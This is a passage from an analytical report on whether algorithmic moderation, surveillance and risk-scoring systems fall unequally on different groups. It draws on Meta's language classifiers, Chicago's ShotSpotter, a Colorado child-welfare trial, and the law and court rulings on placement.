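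Meta dropped a recommendation to track how much hateful content attacks particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources and other priorities. Without a count of missed abuse by target, Meta can't show whether the Hebrew classifier has made Palestinians safer or whether Jewish users face more antisemitic posts than before. BSR had noted that antisemitic posts also went undetected in May 2021, including in small European languages that Meta's staff were poorly equipped to read.

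### The critics' reply

ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) records that 12 civil society groups wrote to Meta in October 2024. They acknowledged improvements but said Meta still removed too much Palestinian content and too little incitement in Hebrew. They asked Meta to publish the accuracy, precision and recall of its Hebrew classifier, which would show whether it works. The final update, 14 months later, didn't include these figures.

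*The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026), published by 7amleh in June 2026, contains the largest set of cases. It analyses 3,520 complaints that users submitted about Facebook and Instagram between 2021 and 2025. Meta reversed its decision in 926 cases (26%) after 7amleh took them up. Cristiano could identify the rule involved in only 1,144 complaints, and 57% of those concerned dangerous individuals and organisations.

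These figures are good evidence that Meta made many mistakes and often failed to explain its decisions. They can't show how often Meta wrongly removes Palestinian posts, because the cases came from people who already believed Meta had wronged them, a limit Cristiano acknowledges. There is also no matching set of Hebrew cases. Cristiano describes the pattern as an intentional erasure of Palestinians, but complaints about outcomes are weak evidence of intent.

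Evidence of missed abuse in Hebrew is harder to interpret. 7amleh says its own AI tool detected more than 2.5 million harmful Hebrew posts in 2024. That count depends on the tool's error rate and on what 7amleh considers harmful, which may differ from what Meta's rules forbid.

Planting test material avoids part of this problem because the tester knows the right answer. The Intercept (2023) reported that Facebook approved advertisements calling for violence that 7amleh had submitted as a test. Advertising review failed, but it was unclear whether Facebook's hostile-speech classifiers missed the threats or Facebook had chosen not to run them on advertisements.

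### Countries and priority tiers

Platforms also decide how much attention each country gets. In October 2021 The Verge reported, based on leaked documents, that Facebook employees had sorted countries into tiers in late 2019 to plan how to protect elections. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, with "war rooms" for monitoring the platform continuously. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy came next, followed by a group of 22 countries. In the rest of the world, employees would step in only if moderators alerted them to election material.

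A high rank on a company's list of countries by risk doesn't guarantee coverage in the languages people use, though such a ranking is a sensible way to set priorities with limited staff. India was in the top tier, yet the leaked documents describe gaps in Hindi and Bengali, though perhaps from a different year than the ranking. Israel was in the second tier and had no Hebrew hostile-speech classifier in May 2021. New America's *Meta's Missteps* cites a 2021 slideshow in which Facebook staff wrote that the lack of classifiers in languages other than English, along with weak "human support", made most of their safety systems much less effective outside the United States.

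Platforms can also apply stricter rules to a place temporarily. BSR reports that Meta named Jerusalem a "temporary high-risk location" on 23 April 2021 and extended the label to all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza on 13 May. Under this label, Meta restricts calls to bring weapons to the location and enforces its rules against veiled threats more strictly. An inventory should record the dates of such changes, since removals may rise after a rule change even if people aren't posting more threats.

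### Accounts that get a second look

Two people can post the same words in the same language and face different checks. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal revealed that Meta's cross-check programme gave special treatment to at least 5.8 million accounts, including those of politicians, celebrities and journalists. When Meta's systems flagged an ordinary user's post as breaking the rules, it normally came down at once. A flagged post from a listed account usually stayed up until further reviewers examined it.

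The Oversight Board's December 2022 opinion on cross-check concluded that Meta had designed the programme mainly around its business interests and hadn't tracked whether it led to more accurate decisions. Meta defended cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes. The Board took this concern seriously, noting that Meta attempted about 100 million enforcement actions a day, which would mean a million mistakes daily even at 99% accuracy. But the extra review took more than five days on average, during which posts that broke the rules could spread.

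Cross-check reduces wrongful removals for listed accounts, but it leaves more abuse in front of the people who see their posts. The Board recommended changing the program rather than abolishing it. Its 32 recommendations included giving priority to accounts whose speech matters for human rights, keeping those accounts separate from business partners, and hiding the most harmful posts during review. In 2023, Meta accepted most of the recommendations at least in part.

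The second review is a safeguard that some groups may lack, as with the busier officers in the facial recognition example. Without it, a Palestinian journalist could lose an account during a war over a post that reviewers would have cleared for a celebrity. To test this, an auditor would need data on listed accounts per 1,000 users in each country and language, and on wrongful removals for listed and unlisted accounts.

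### What European law makes platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a common format, which cover July to December 2025. The table gives some of the overall figures. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flagged.

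| Platform | Precision | Recall | Breakdown by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | All 24 |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | All 24 |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country instead |
| YouTube, user content | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country instead |

Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, although its recall suggests that its systems miss nearly half of what they should catch. Both can be true because most posts are harmless. In the example of languages A and B, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate. Precision and recall are more useful, but the platforms may have calculated them differently. YouTube's recall of 0.15% for user content, compared with 99.96% for advertisements, is so low that YouTube probably used a different method.

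The Act also created a public database in which platforms explain each moderation decision. Auditors could use it to count removals by language, but the language field is optional. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that only about half the records had this field filled in, and all of those came from Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

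*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of human moderators for each language with the volume of posts in that language. Millions of EU users on smaller platforms, including X, post in languages that no moderator covers. For the same volume of posts, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X.

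Small languages don't always do worst by this measure. The Media Leader reports that X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. Comparing moderator numbers with the volume of posts is imprecise, since some companies use the same Spanish or Portuguese speakers for content from outside the EU. Trujillo and colleagues also found that X's staffing data listed more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

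Hebrew and Arabic aren't official EU languages, so the duty to publish accuracy by language doesn't cover the two languages in the BSR review.

### Fewer automatic checks since 2025

In January 2025 Meta began relying more on user reports and less on its own searches to find hateful content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Meta said it would keep automated searches for the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. From January to June 2025, software still made about half of Facebook's removals for hateful conduct in the EU.

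When moderation relies on reports, coverage depends on who sees a post and whether they object. Hateful posts in a group whose members all agree with them may never be reported, much as crimes in parts of Bogotá were never reported to the police. The effect may also differ between Arabic and Hebrew. If Meta still searches automatically for support for terrorist organisations, it still checks automatically for violations of the rule that fell hardest on Palestinians, while action on hostile speech in either language depends more on reports. This is an inference from the policy, and Meta has published no figures by language to test it.

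Suppose the platform in the example of languages A and B switched off A's classifier, and A's users reported posts as often as B's. Wrongful removals in A would fall from 5 to 0.1 per 1,000 users, and missed abuse would rise from 5 to 15.1. The gap between the languages would disappear, but only because A's users had lost the classifier's protection. An auditor should therefore report the level of each harm as well as the difference between groups.

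According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of most kinds of violating content stayed about the same in late 2025, and Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter. For 200 billion items, an error rate below 0.1% could mean almost 200 million wrongful removals.

According to the same update, Meta is deploying more advanced AI for moderation. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* reports that the Oversight Board has asked for comments on the use of large language models. These models learn from many languages at once, so they could make it cheaper to cover languages with little training data. They could still misread a dialect, and a company would have to decide where to use them.

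Meta's published prevalence figures are global, so they are a poor guide to differences between languages, countries or accounts. If a language accounts for 1% of what people view and has an average share of hateful content, tripling that share would raise the global figure by only 2%.

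## Deciding whether unequal placement is justified, and what to change

A gap in exposure can be unjust or a sensible use of scarce resources. Police who put most of their cameras where most robberies happen will scan some groups more than others, but spreading them evenly might protect fewer people. To judge a placement, an auditor needs to know how it helps and harms the people it covers, and whether another arrangement would do better.

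### The case for covering some people more

Need is rarely equal, and few organisations can afford to cover everyone. If a system helps the people it covers, placing it where need is greatest does the most good, often for groups that have had little help before. An even split would shift protection from people who need it to people who hardly do.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses American diabetes data to show how screening the same share of each group can leave patients in both worse off. Earlier research suggests that screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%, which covers 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to test white patients with a risk of only about 1%, for whom the test is more trouble than it is worth, and turn away Asian patients with a risk just under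 2.5%, who would benefit.

An even split can also achieve nearly as much as the most efficient one. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that pays for rides to court, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse and so their rides cost more. The most efficient plan gets 730 more people to court and gives Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides lowers that increase to 710.

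*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows mathematically that ranking people strictly by need becomes harsher as money runs short. Suppose an agency ranks 100 people as high need and 100 as low need. Group X has 80 of the high-need people and 20 of the low-need people, and group Y has 20 and 80. With 150 places, 90% of X and 60% of Y get one. With 100 places, 80% of X and 20% of Y do. Reserving 30 of the 100 places for low-need people would change the shares to 62% and 38%, but 30 high-need people would go without.

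People usually want tests, rides and places. The argument also applies to a camera or a microphone only if the people living near it benefit on balance.

### Did gunshot detection help the districts that had it?

Chicago is a good test case because the city installed ShotSpotter first in the districts with the most gun violence. Supporters say the system gets officers to victims sooner. In the Michigan Chronicle article *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, the criminologist Eric Piza summarises his team's research, which found that alerts in Kansas City came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same gunfire. Officers in both cities also stopped their cars closer to the reported gunfire.

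The time saved in Chicago is in dispute. South Side Weekly obtained a police report in which officers reached ShotSpotter alerts more than two minutes faster than 911 calls between 2018 and early 2024. The report used arrival times that officers logged themselves. Researchers at Northeastern University used GPS data from patrol cars and found a gain of only about ten seconds. The GPS figure is probably more reliable, since officers often forget to log their arrival.

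Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024) reports that Piza's team found improvements in locating victims and recovering evidence. But the system did not lead to more arrests or convictions for gun crimes, or reduce those crimes.

The best evidence of a large benefit concerns survival. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites an analysis by the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors. About 17% of shooting victims died overall, and the rate was about 4 percentage points lower where there were sensors. With 2,124 shootings in covered areas in 2023, that difference amounts to about 85 lives a year. The Crime Lab put the chance that the technology saves this many lives at about three in four, and the estimate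 in the working paper mentioned earlier was 49. These estimates are compatible with Piza's findings, because reaching victims sooner could save them without preventing any shootings. SoundThinking sells the system and chose which studies to cite, but even the lower estimate, if correct, would justify many wasted trips.

### Slower help for everyone else

Each trip also takes officers away from other calls. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) compared 911 response times before and after each Chicago district got sensors, using districts without them to allow for citywide trends. Once a district had sensors, dispatchers took 22% longer to send officers to emergencies unrelated to gunfire. Officers took 13% longer to arrive and were 9% less likely to make an arrest.

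In a 2024 draft, Topper and Ferrazares found that dispatch slowed by about one minute and arrival by about two. Officers spent about 75 officer-hours a day answering roughly 70 alerts, and the delays were longer when fewer officers were on duty. They found no significant change in gun arrests or in the number of gun crime victims. The arrival figure is weaker because 45% of arrival times were missing, while the dispatch times were complete. The results also changed when they left out the ten districts that never had sensors.

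The delays matter for judging placement because residents of the districts with sensors also waited longer for help with other emergencies. Chicago normally sends officers from the district where a call comes from, and Topper and Ferrazares found no delay in neighbouring districts.

Chicago's decision to switch the sensors off allows another check. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that response times to the most serious non-gunshot calls fell by 4.2 minutes in areas that had lost their sensors, about twice the drop elsewhere. SoundThinking fairly objects that this compares summer with winter. The project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which avoids that problem. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that had lost sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference of about 1.3 minutes is consistent with Topper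 and Ferrazares' estimate.

The comparison still isn't conclusive, since the covered areas have much more crime and their response times might have changed differently anyway. The analysis also leaves out gunshot calls, where removing the sensors would do the most harm. Homicides fell by 32% in areas that lost sensors, but also by 34% in the police's crime hot spots. Violence was falling for other reasons, so these figures do not show whether the sensors had been saving lives.

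The evidence therefore suggests that the sensors have a small, uncertain chance of saving a shooting victim's life. There is stronger evidence that they delay the response to other 911 callers in the same districts. Chicago could have reduced the delay by hiring more officers, so the case for the sensors depends partly on staffing.

### Changing whom an agency visits

A system can help people without increasing the number of exposures. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A model scored each child from 1 to 20 on the predicted chance of entering foster care within two years, based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. Teams could see the scores only for a randomly chosen group of families. The trial covered 4,681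 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

In hospital records, children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer injury admissions, a result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined measure of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell, and that result was significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated different families rather than more families. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score automatically would have worked less well, because the workers also knew about the current allegation.

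The estimated benefit was largest for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls. The gaps between these groups and other children narrowed by 50% to 80%, but the narrowing was not statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result because of a software error, which the 2026 version corrects. The trial is good evidence that the score helped children in general, but only suggestive evidence that it helped disadvantaged children most.

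The effect on exposure was large but uncertain. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with the tool investigated both groups at about the same rate. But the trial included only 170 Black children, so the true effect could be quite different. It also began after someone had reported the family, so it can't show whether people report some groups too readily.

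### When the need itself comes from injustice

A placement can follow real need and still seem unfair if past injustice created that need. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two imaginary police systems. One forecasts crime from historical records and sends patrols to the areas with the highest forecasts. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, this system searches footage from nearby cameras for suspects and directs officers to the scene.

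Both systems send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where segregation and poverty have concentrated violent crime, and both expose innocent residents there to more stops. The paper argues that the forecasting system is still the less fair of the two. Its test is whether the evidence would still point to crime in a similar society without the injustice. Footage of a robbery would still show a crime, but crime records would be a much poorer guide to future crime, because crime would be less concentrated in particular places without segregation and disinvestment. The paper concludes that police should be more cautious about using evidence that fails this test to impose burdens.

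Some forecasting passes this test. Records of thefts at a busy station pass because crowds attract pickpockets in any society, and a run of break-ins on one block also passes. Loi and colleagues name PredPol as a system that fails, but the two parts of its formula, described earlier, seem to differ. The background rate seems to fail because it reflects long-standing concentrations of crime, while the extra weight on recent burglaries seems to pass because it describes a pattern that could occur anywhere.

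The paper assumes evenly spread cameras and notes that uneven ones would raise a separate concern about who bears the burden of surveillance. Its test helps show where that concern arises. Footage from a poor district is as sound as footage from a rich one, so it passes. But if police chose the district because of its crime record, that choice may rest on evidence that fails the test. On this reading, face-scanning cameras on a crowded shopping street are easier to defend than cameras in a deprived suburb with the same crime rate.

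The argument is limited in the case of gunshot sensors, because someone who has just been shot needs help whether or not shootings would cluster in that area in a fairer society. Loi and colleagues allow for this by treating supportive uses differently. If injustice created the need, they argue, that is an extra reason to provide support such as better street lighting or community mediation. A gunshot alert could be supportive or not, depending on whether the officers who arrive give first aid or search bystanders.

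### Equal need, unequal risk

Critics of need-based placement also point out that the same police visit can be more dangerous for some people than for others. Adding the benefit of an exposure to the earlier formula for burden shows why this matters:

net benefit per person = exposure rate × (benefit of one exposure − cost of one exposure − error rate per exposure × severity)

Suppose two districts have the same number of shootings, and a visit by officers after an alert brings residents 10 units of benefit in each. In one district, a visit also does 4 units of harm on average, counting mistakes. In the other, officers stop and search more people, and the average harm is 12 units. A hundred visits would produce a net gain of 600 units in the first district and a net loss of 200 in the second. Identical coverage would therefore help one district and harm the other, despite their equal need.

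WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) reports that Chicago Mayor Johnson blamed ShotSpotter for the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom an officer shot in 2021 while responding to an alert. The city also agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a lawsuit alleging that officers used alerts as a pretext for stops and searches.

The Office of Justice Programs' *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* reports that Piza's research found no increase in police enforcement compared with 911 calls. If that means an alert is no more likely than a call to end in a stop, it counters the claim that alerts are unusually dangerous, but not the claim that there are too many of them. According to Topper and Ferrazares, ShotSpotter roughly doubled the number of gunfire reports that Chicago officers had to rush to, so the total risk could rise even if the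 risk per visit stayed the same.

This objection shows that police should make each visit less risky before they make more visits, but it does not rule out using a system in high-need districts.

### What each remedy changes

The table compares remedies using the earlier example of two groups of 100,000 people and one false alert in every 50,000 scans. It assumes that every false alert leads to a wrongful stop unless a check catches it.

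| Change | Scans per person per year (A, B) | Wrongful stops per year (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 3 | 24, 6 |
| Raise the alert threshold so that the error rate halves | 12, 3 | 12, 3 |
| Cap scans at 6 per person | 5, 3 | 10, 6 |
| Add a check in A that catches three in four false alerts | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |
| Scan A as rarely as B | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| Share the same scans evenly | 7.5, 7.5 | 15, 15 |
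| Scan B as often as A | 12, 12 | 24, 24 |
| Withdraw the system | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

**Raising the threshold** is quick and helps A most in absolute terms, but leaves the ratio at 4. It also makes the system miss more of the people police are looking for, as Mansfield's test of the Met's software showed.

**Capping repeat exposure** helps the people who pass the cameras most often. Under the table's assumptions, half of group A is scanned 20 times a year and half 4 times, while nobody in group B is scanned more than 5 times. Enforcing a cap on each person would require police to store every face, which would be more intrusive than the scans. Limiting the number of days cameras are used at each site is cruder but needs no personal data.

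**Safeguards in heavily covered places** can equalise wrongful stops without scanning people in B more often. They need funding, though, and in the earlier example the officers covering group A were too busy to check alerts properly. People in A would also still be scanned four times as often. For gunshot sensors, useful safeguards would include enough officers to answer other emergencies and a rule that an alert alone does not justify a stop.

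**Moving or rotating a system** spreads the burden. It also lets police collect records in places they would otherwise rarely visit, which weakens the feedback loop in which existing records send police back to the same places. Little is lost if the sites have similar need. London's hotspot rule makes many places eligible for live facial recognition, so the Met could rotate among them. Rotation is harder to justify if it takes a system away from the only place with a serious problem.

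**Covering everyone** can expose many people for little benefit. Suppose sensors raise 100 false alerts a year in every district. In a district with 900 real shootings, 90% of alerts would be real, but in a district with 20, only 17% would be. According to WTTW News, Chicago's 2026 budget set aside $5 million that could be spent on the citywide network the city had asked for, down from $9 million in the 2025 budget. Spreading a smaller budget over a larger area could leave the districts with the most shootings worse protected.

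**Extending a protective system** is different because it need not make anyone worse off. In the earlier bank example, extending scam protection to telephone payments would cut the number of successful scams against group B to group A's level. But most protective systems also cause some harm. Meta's Hebrew classifier probably reduced abuse aimed at Palestinians, while exposing Hebrew speakers to more wrongful removals.

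**Withdrawal** ends both the harm and the benefit. It is the right choice if the system does more harm than good even with safeguards, or if its operator can't show any benefit after years of use. The people it covers may still want the system. Peter Chico, a council member for Chicago's Southeast Side, told WTTW News "My community wants this tool", although response times to other emergencies had improved there after the sensors were shut off.

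### Making group B worse off

Scanning group B as often as group A would make the harm equal, with 24 wrongful stops in each. Total wrongful stops would rise from 30 to 48, and nobody in group A would be better off. Police could get the same result by using worse software on group B that gave one false alert in every 12,500 scans. An audit that measured only the gap between the groups would rate either change as highly as cutting group A's stops to 6.

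Philosophers call this levelling down. The main argument for it is that wealthier or more influential people might demand better safeguards for everyone if they faced the same scans. But group B would certainly be harmed, and better safeguards might not follow. It is also hard to justify stopping 18 more innocent people a year in the hope that some of their complaints will lead to reform.

Sharing the existing scans evenly is more defensible, because wrongful stops fall by 9 in group A and rise by 9 in group B. Whether this reduces total harm depends on how much harm a wrongful stop does to people in each group. If it does twice as much harm to someone in group A, the total falls from 54 units to 45. If it does equal harm in both groups, the total stays the same, and fairness is the only argument for sharing.

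Changes that reduce harm in A without making B worse off should come first. Raising B's exposure needs its own justification, such as evidence that people in B also need the system.

### Who should choose

People who live with a system may weigh its benefits and drawbacks differently from an auditor, which is a reason to ask them. Chicago asked its voters in a November referendum, and about 447,000 people backed gunshot detection (Hecke, 2026, *Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago*). But the vote was citywide and included many people who had never lived near a sensor. Results from the 12 districts that had ShotSpotter would be more informative.

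Some council members proposed letting each ward decide whether to keep its sensors. South Side Weekly reports that the sponsor, whose own ward had about 75 sensors, thought the mayor had ended the system unilaterally. But Chicago's wards and police districts don't line up, and the 21st Ward overlaps with three districts. Officers answer alerts across their whole district, so a ward that voted against sensors could still wait longer for help because neighbouring wards had voted for them.

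## What laws, audit rules and AI evaluations ask about placement

Voters and councils can debate a system's placement only if someone has recorded whom it reaches. None of the five related rules compared in the table requires comparing the people a system reaches with those it leaves out.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must record about people | What they must record about places and times |
|---|---|---|---|
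| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers using hiring software | Number of applicants in each sex and race category | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private firms | Categories of people likely to be affected, without numbers | Period and frequency of use |
| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | Whether clients are vulnerable | Nothing specific |
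| Oakland, surveillance ordinance | City departments | Race of each person subject to the technology, unless waived | Use in each police area |
| Seattle, surveillance ordinance | City departments | Disproportionate effects, with no set measure | Factors that decide where and when it is used |

### New York's bias audit

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It covers software that scores or sorts people applying for jobs or promotions, and an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. For each group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects and divides it by the highest share for any group. The employer must publish this figure, called the impact ratio, and the number of applicants in each group.

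Calculating an exposure rate from those numbers would also require the total number of people who applied to the employer, including those whose applications the software never scored.

Suppose 5,000 people apply to a retailer. Of these, 4,000 want shop or warehouse jobs, and half of them are Black. The other 1,000 want head-office jobs, and 100 of them are Black. The retailer uses software to score video interviews for shop and warehouse jobs only, and the software passes 40% of the interviews by Black applicants and 40% of the rest. The impact ratio is 1, a perfect result. But the software is used on 95% of the retailer's Black applicants and 69% of the others.

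The published numbers may not describe the employer's own applicants, because auditors can pool data from several employers, and a company that has never used a tool can rely on an audit of other companies' data.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that this pattern is common. Employers use automated personality tests and one-way video interviews mostly for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build them. The harm falls mainly on people with lower incomes, and he calls it "invisible" to definitions of fairness that examine one system at a time. He gives no figures for how often each kind of applicant faces these tools.

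Narayanan also complains that bias audits have become a ritual that ignores a more basic problem. He knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its software predicts job performance. Measuring exposure would address his point about lower-paid workers, but it wouldn't show whether the software can predict performance. Even if the retailer scored every applicant for every job, so that exposure was equal, the software might still be rejecting people at random.

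### Impact assessments in Europe and Canada

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to covering placement. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how long and how often they intend to use it, "the categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected", the risks to those groups, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

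An agency could meet these requirements by writing that it will score benefit claimants every month for three years. It would not have to say how many claimants belong to each group, which benefits it had decided not to check, or why. A careful agency could still include this information under the assessment's existing headings.

The duty has also been delayed. High-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and access to essential services. Article 27 is in the delayed part of the Act and mostly concerns these systems, so the new date should apply to it.

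Police use of live face recognition is an exception. Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, already requires an Article 27 assessment for that use, and national law must limit when and where police use it and whom they look for. These rules do not bind police in London, because Britain is outside the EU.

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire, and a higher score brings stricter review. The score rises if clients are vulnerable, the stakes are high, or the effects are long-lasting or hard to reverse. These questions mostly concern the severity of harm, so a department that uses software on 500 claims could get the same score as one that uses it on 500,000.

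### City surveillance ordinances

Oakland's 2018 ordinance has the most direct requirement of the five. Departments that use surveillance technology must report each year where they deployed it, by police area. The report must also identify "the race of each person that was subject to the technology's use".

The city's Privacy Advisory Commission can waive the second requirement if collecting the data would be too burdensome or too intrusive. For example, a number-plate reader records cars, so to find each driver's race the police would have to look up thousands of people they have no reason to investigate. Estimating race from the neighbourhood or a sample of drivers would be less intrusive, though the ordinance does not prescribe either method.

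A Seattle ordinance requires a department that wants a surveillance technology to first explain the factors that will determine "where, when, and how the technology is deployed". Reviewers then examine each year how often departments used it, whether the pattern is changing, and whether it has disproportionate effects on disadvantaged groups. These reviews would catch a change like the tripling of gunshot alerts in Chicago. But the ordinance exempts cameras that only record traffic violations, so it would not cover a system like Chicago's speed cameras.

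Even the better ordinances apply only to a city's own use of surveillance technology. They don't cover employers, banks or social media companies.

### Disparate impact after 2025

Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group much more than another without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the disparity. A disparate impact lawsuit over placement would need the kind of comparison that an exposure ratio provides.

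The federal government has largely stopped using the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority and the attorney general to start repealing the rules that rely on it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars race discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, including most police forces.

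This matters for police technology because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens can't sue under those rules, which left enforcement to the government. EPIC's petition to the Justice Department over the placement of gunshot sensors therefore has much less chance of success than when EPIC filed it.

An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to housing, so people can still sue in both fields. Some states go further. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets people sue state and local governments over methods of administration that have a racially discriminatory effect, so Chicago residents may be able to sue under it.

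Employment law might not help the retailer's applicants, though, because the usual claim is about who gets the job, and the software passes both groups at the same rate. Applicants would have to persuade a court that being scored by software is itself a disadvantage.

### The High Court's ruling on London's cameras

In 2024, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system mistook Shaun Thompson for his brother. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy on the technology. The judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), dismissed their claim in April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

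Interference with privacy must be "in accordance with the law", which means that published rules must limit officers' discretion enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy failed this test because it let the Met put cameras almost anywhere busy. They did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate.

According to the judgment, the Met finds the crime hotspots where it may deploy by dividing London into hexagons with 200-metre sides. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes did and the number of days on which they occurred, and adjusts the score to account for neighbouring hexagons. The top quarter of hexagons in each command area qualify as hotspots.

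A hexagon of that size covers about 0.1 square kilometres, so London has roughly 15,000 of them, of which about 3,800 are hotspots. The Met made 231 deployments in 2025, so it used at most about 6% of the hotspots. Many of them could not fit a camera van, but officers still have a wide choice.

Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated for the claimants that police could deploy cameras in 85% of London, counting the routes into hotspots. He revised this to 62% after the Met objected that he had included rivers and private land. The Met's figure was 7.6%, which covered only the parts of hotspots where a camera could physically go. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. They reasoned that the size of the area a policy covers does not determine whether it is lawful, and that other rules narrow officers' choices. The policy ties two of the five watchlist categories for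 a crime hotspot to the offences common there, and officers must judge each deployment proportionate.

The claimants' barrister argued that the policy could lead to disproportionate deployment in areas where ethnic minorities live. Holgate and Farbey accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the legal test, but found that the risk of race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". The claimants also brought no claim under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. So the court did not decide whether the Met's choice of sites discriminates. Inforrm, a law blog, reports that Thompson intends to appeal.

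### Bridges and the duty to find out

The Court of Appeal went further on equality in an earlier case, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), which concerned similar cameras in Cardiff. The campaigner Edward Bridges had come within range of them there twice, and he won on three of five grounds. The court found that South Wales Police had no clear rules on where to use the cameras or whom to put on a watchlist, that its data protection assessment was deficient, and that it had breached the equality duty.

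The force had never checked whether its software was biased. It relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, in which 98% of the correct matches and 98.5% of the false ones were of people he classed as white north European. The court found this inadequate because nobody knew the racial makeup of all the people who had walked past. The software deleted their data almost immediately, which the court regarded as an important safeguard.

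The Court of Appeal also rejected the argument that a human check on each alert was enough. It saw no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the duty concerns the process, and a public body without the relevant information must take reasonable steps to get it.

In *Bridges* that duty concerned errors, but the court's reasoning doesn't seem to limit it to them, since the court described the duty as a safeguard against policies that look neutral but affect some groups disproportionately. A rule that sends cameras to the top quarter of each command area is such a policy. A claimant could therefore ask what the Met did to find out whom its chosen sites expose. According to Inforrm, the policy says only that officers "should consider" whether a deployment is likely to affect protected groups.

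Arguments based on how many people are affected are harder to win. The *Bridges* court held that the intrusion on someone who passes the cameras but isn't on the list is negligible, and that it doesn't become weightier because many others experience the same. The court thereby rejected adding up small burdens across a population, which the formula for burden per person does. Under the Met's policy, however, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

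### Evidence for a fuller challenge

Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, who study police use of AI, write that the Thompson case had no systematic data on misidentification by ethnicity, on who is most exposed to the cameras, or on whether the tactic works better than other uses of police time. Outsiders also could not assess the watchlists, because the Met deletes them within 24 hours. The judges thought the force may have used the same list in different places, because some lists were identical in size, but the claimants had not pleaded the point.

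A challenge to placement would need two further comparisons, one of which involves the ethnic makeup of the people scanned. Observers could record the apparent ethnicity of a random sample of passers-by without storing any faces. If 30% of a sample of 1,000 were Black, the true share would probably be within three percentage points of 30%, though observers will sometimes misjudge ethnicity.

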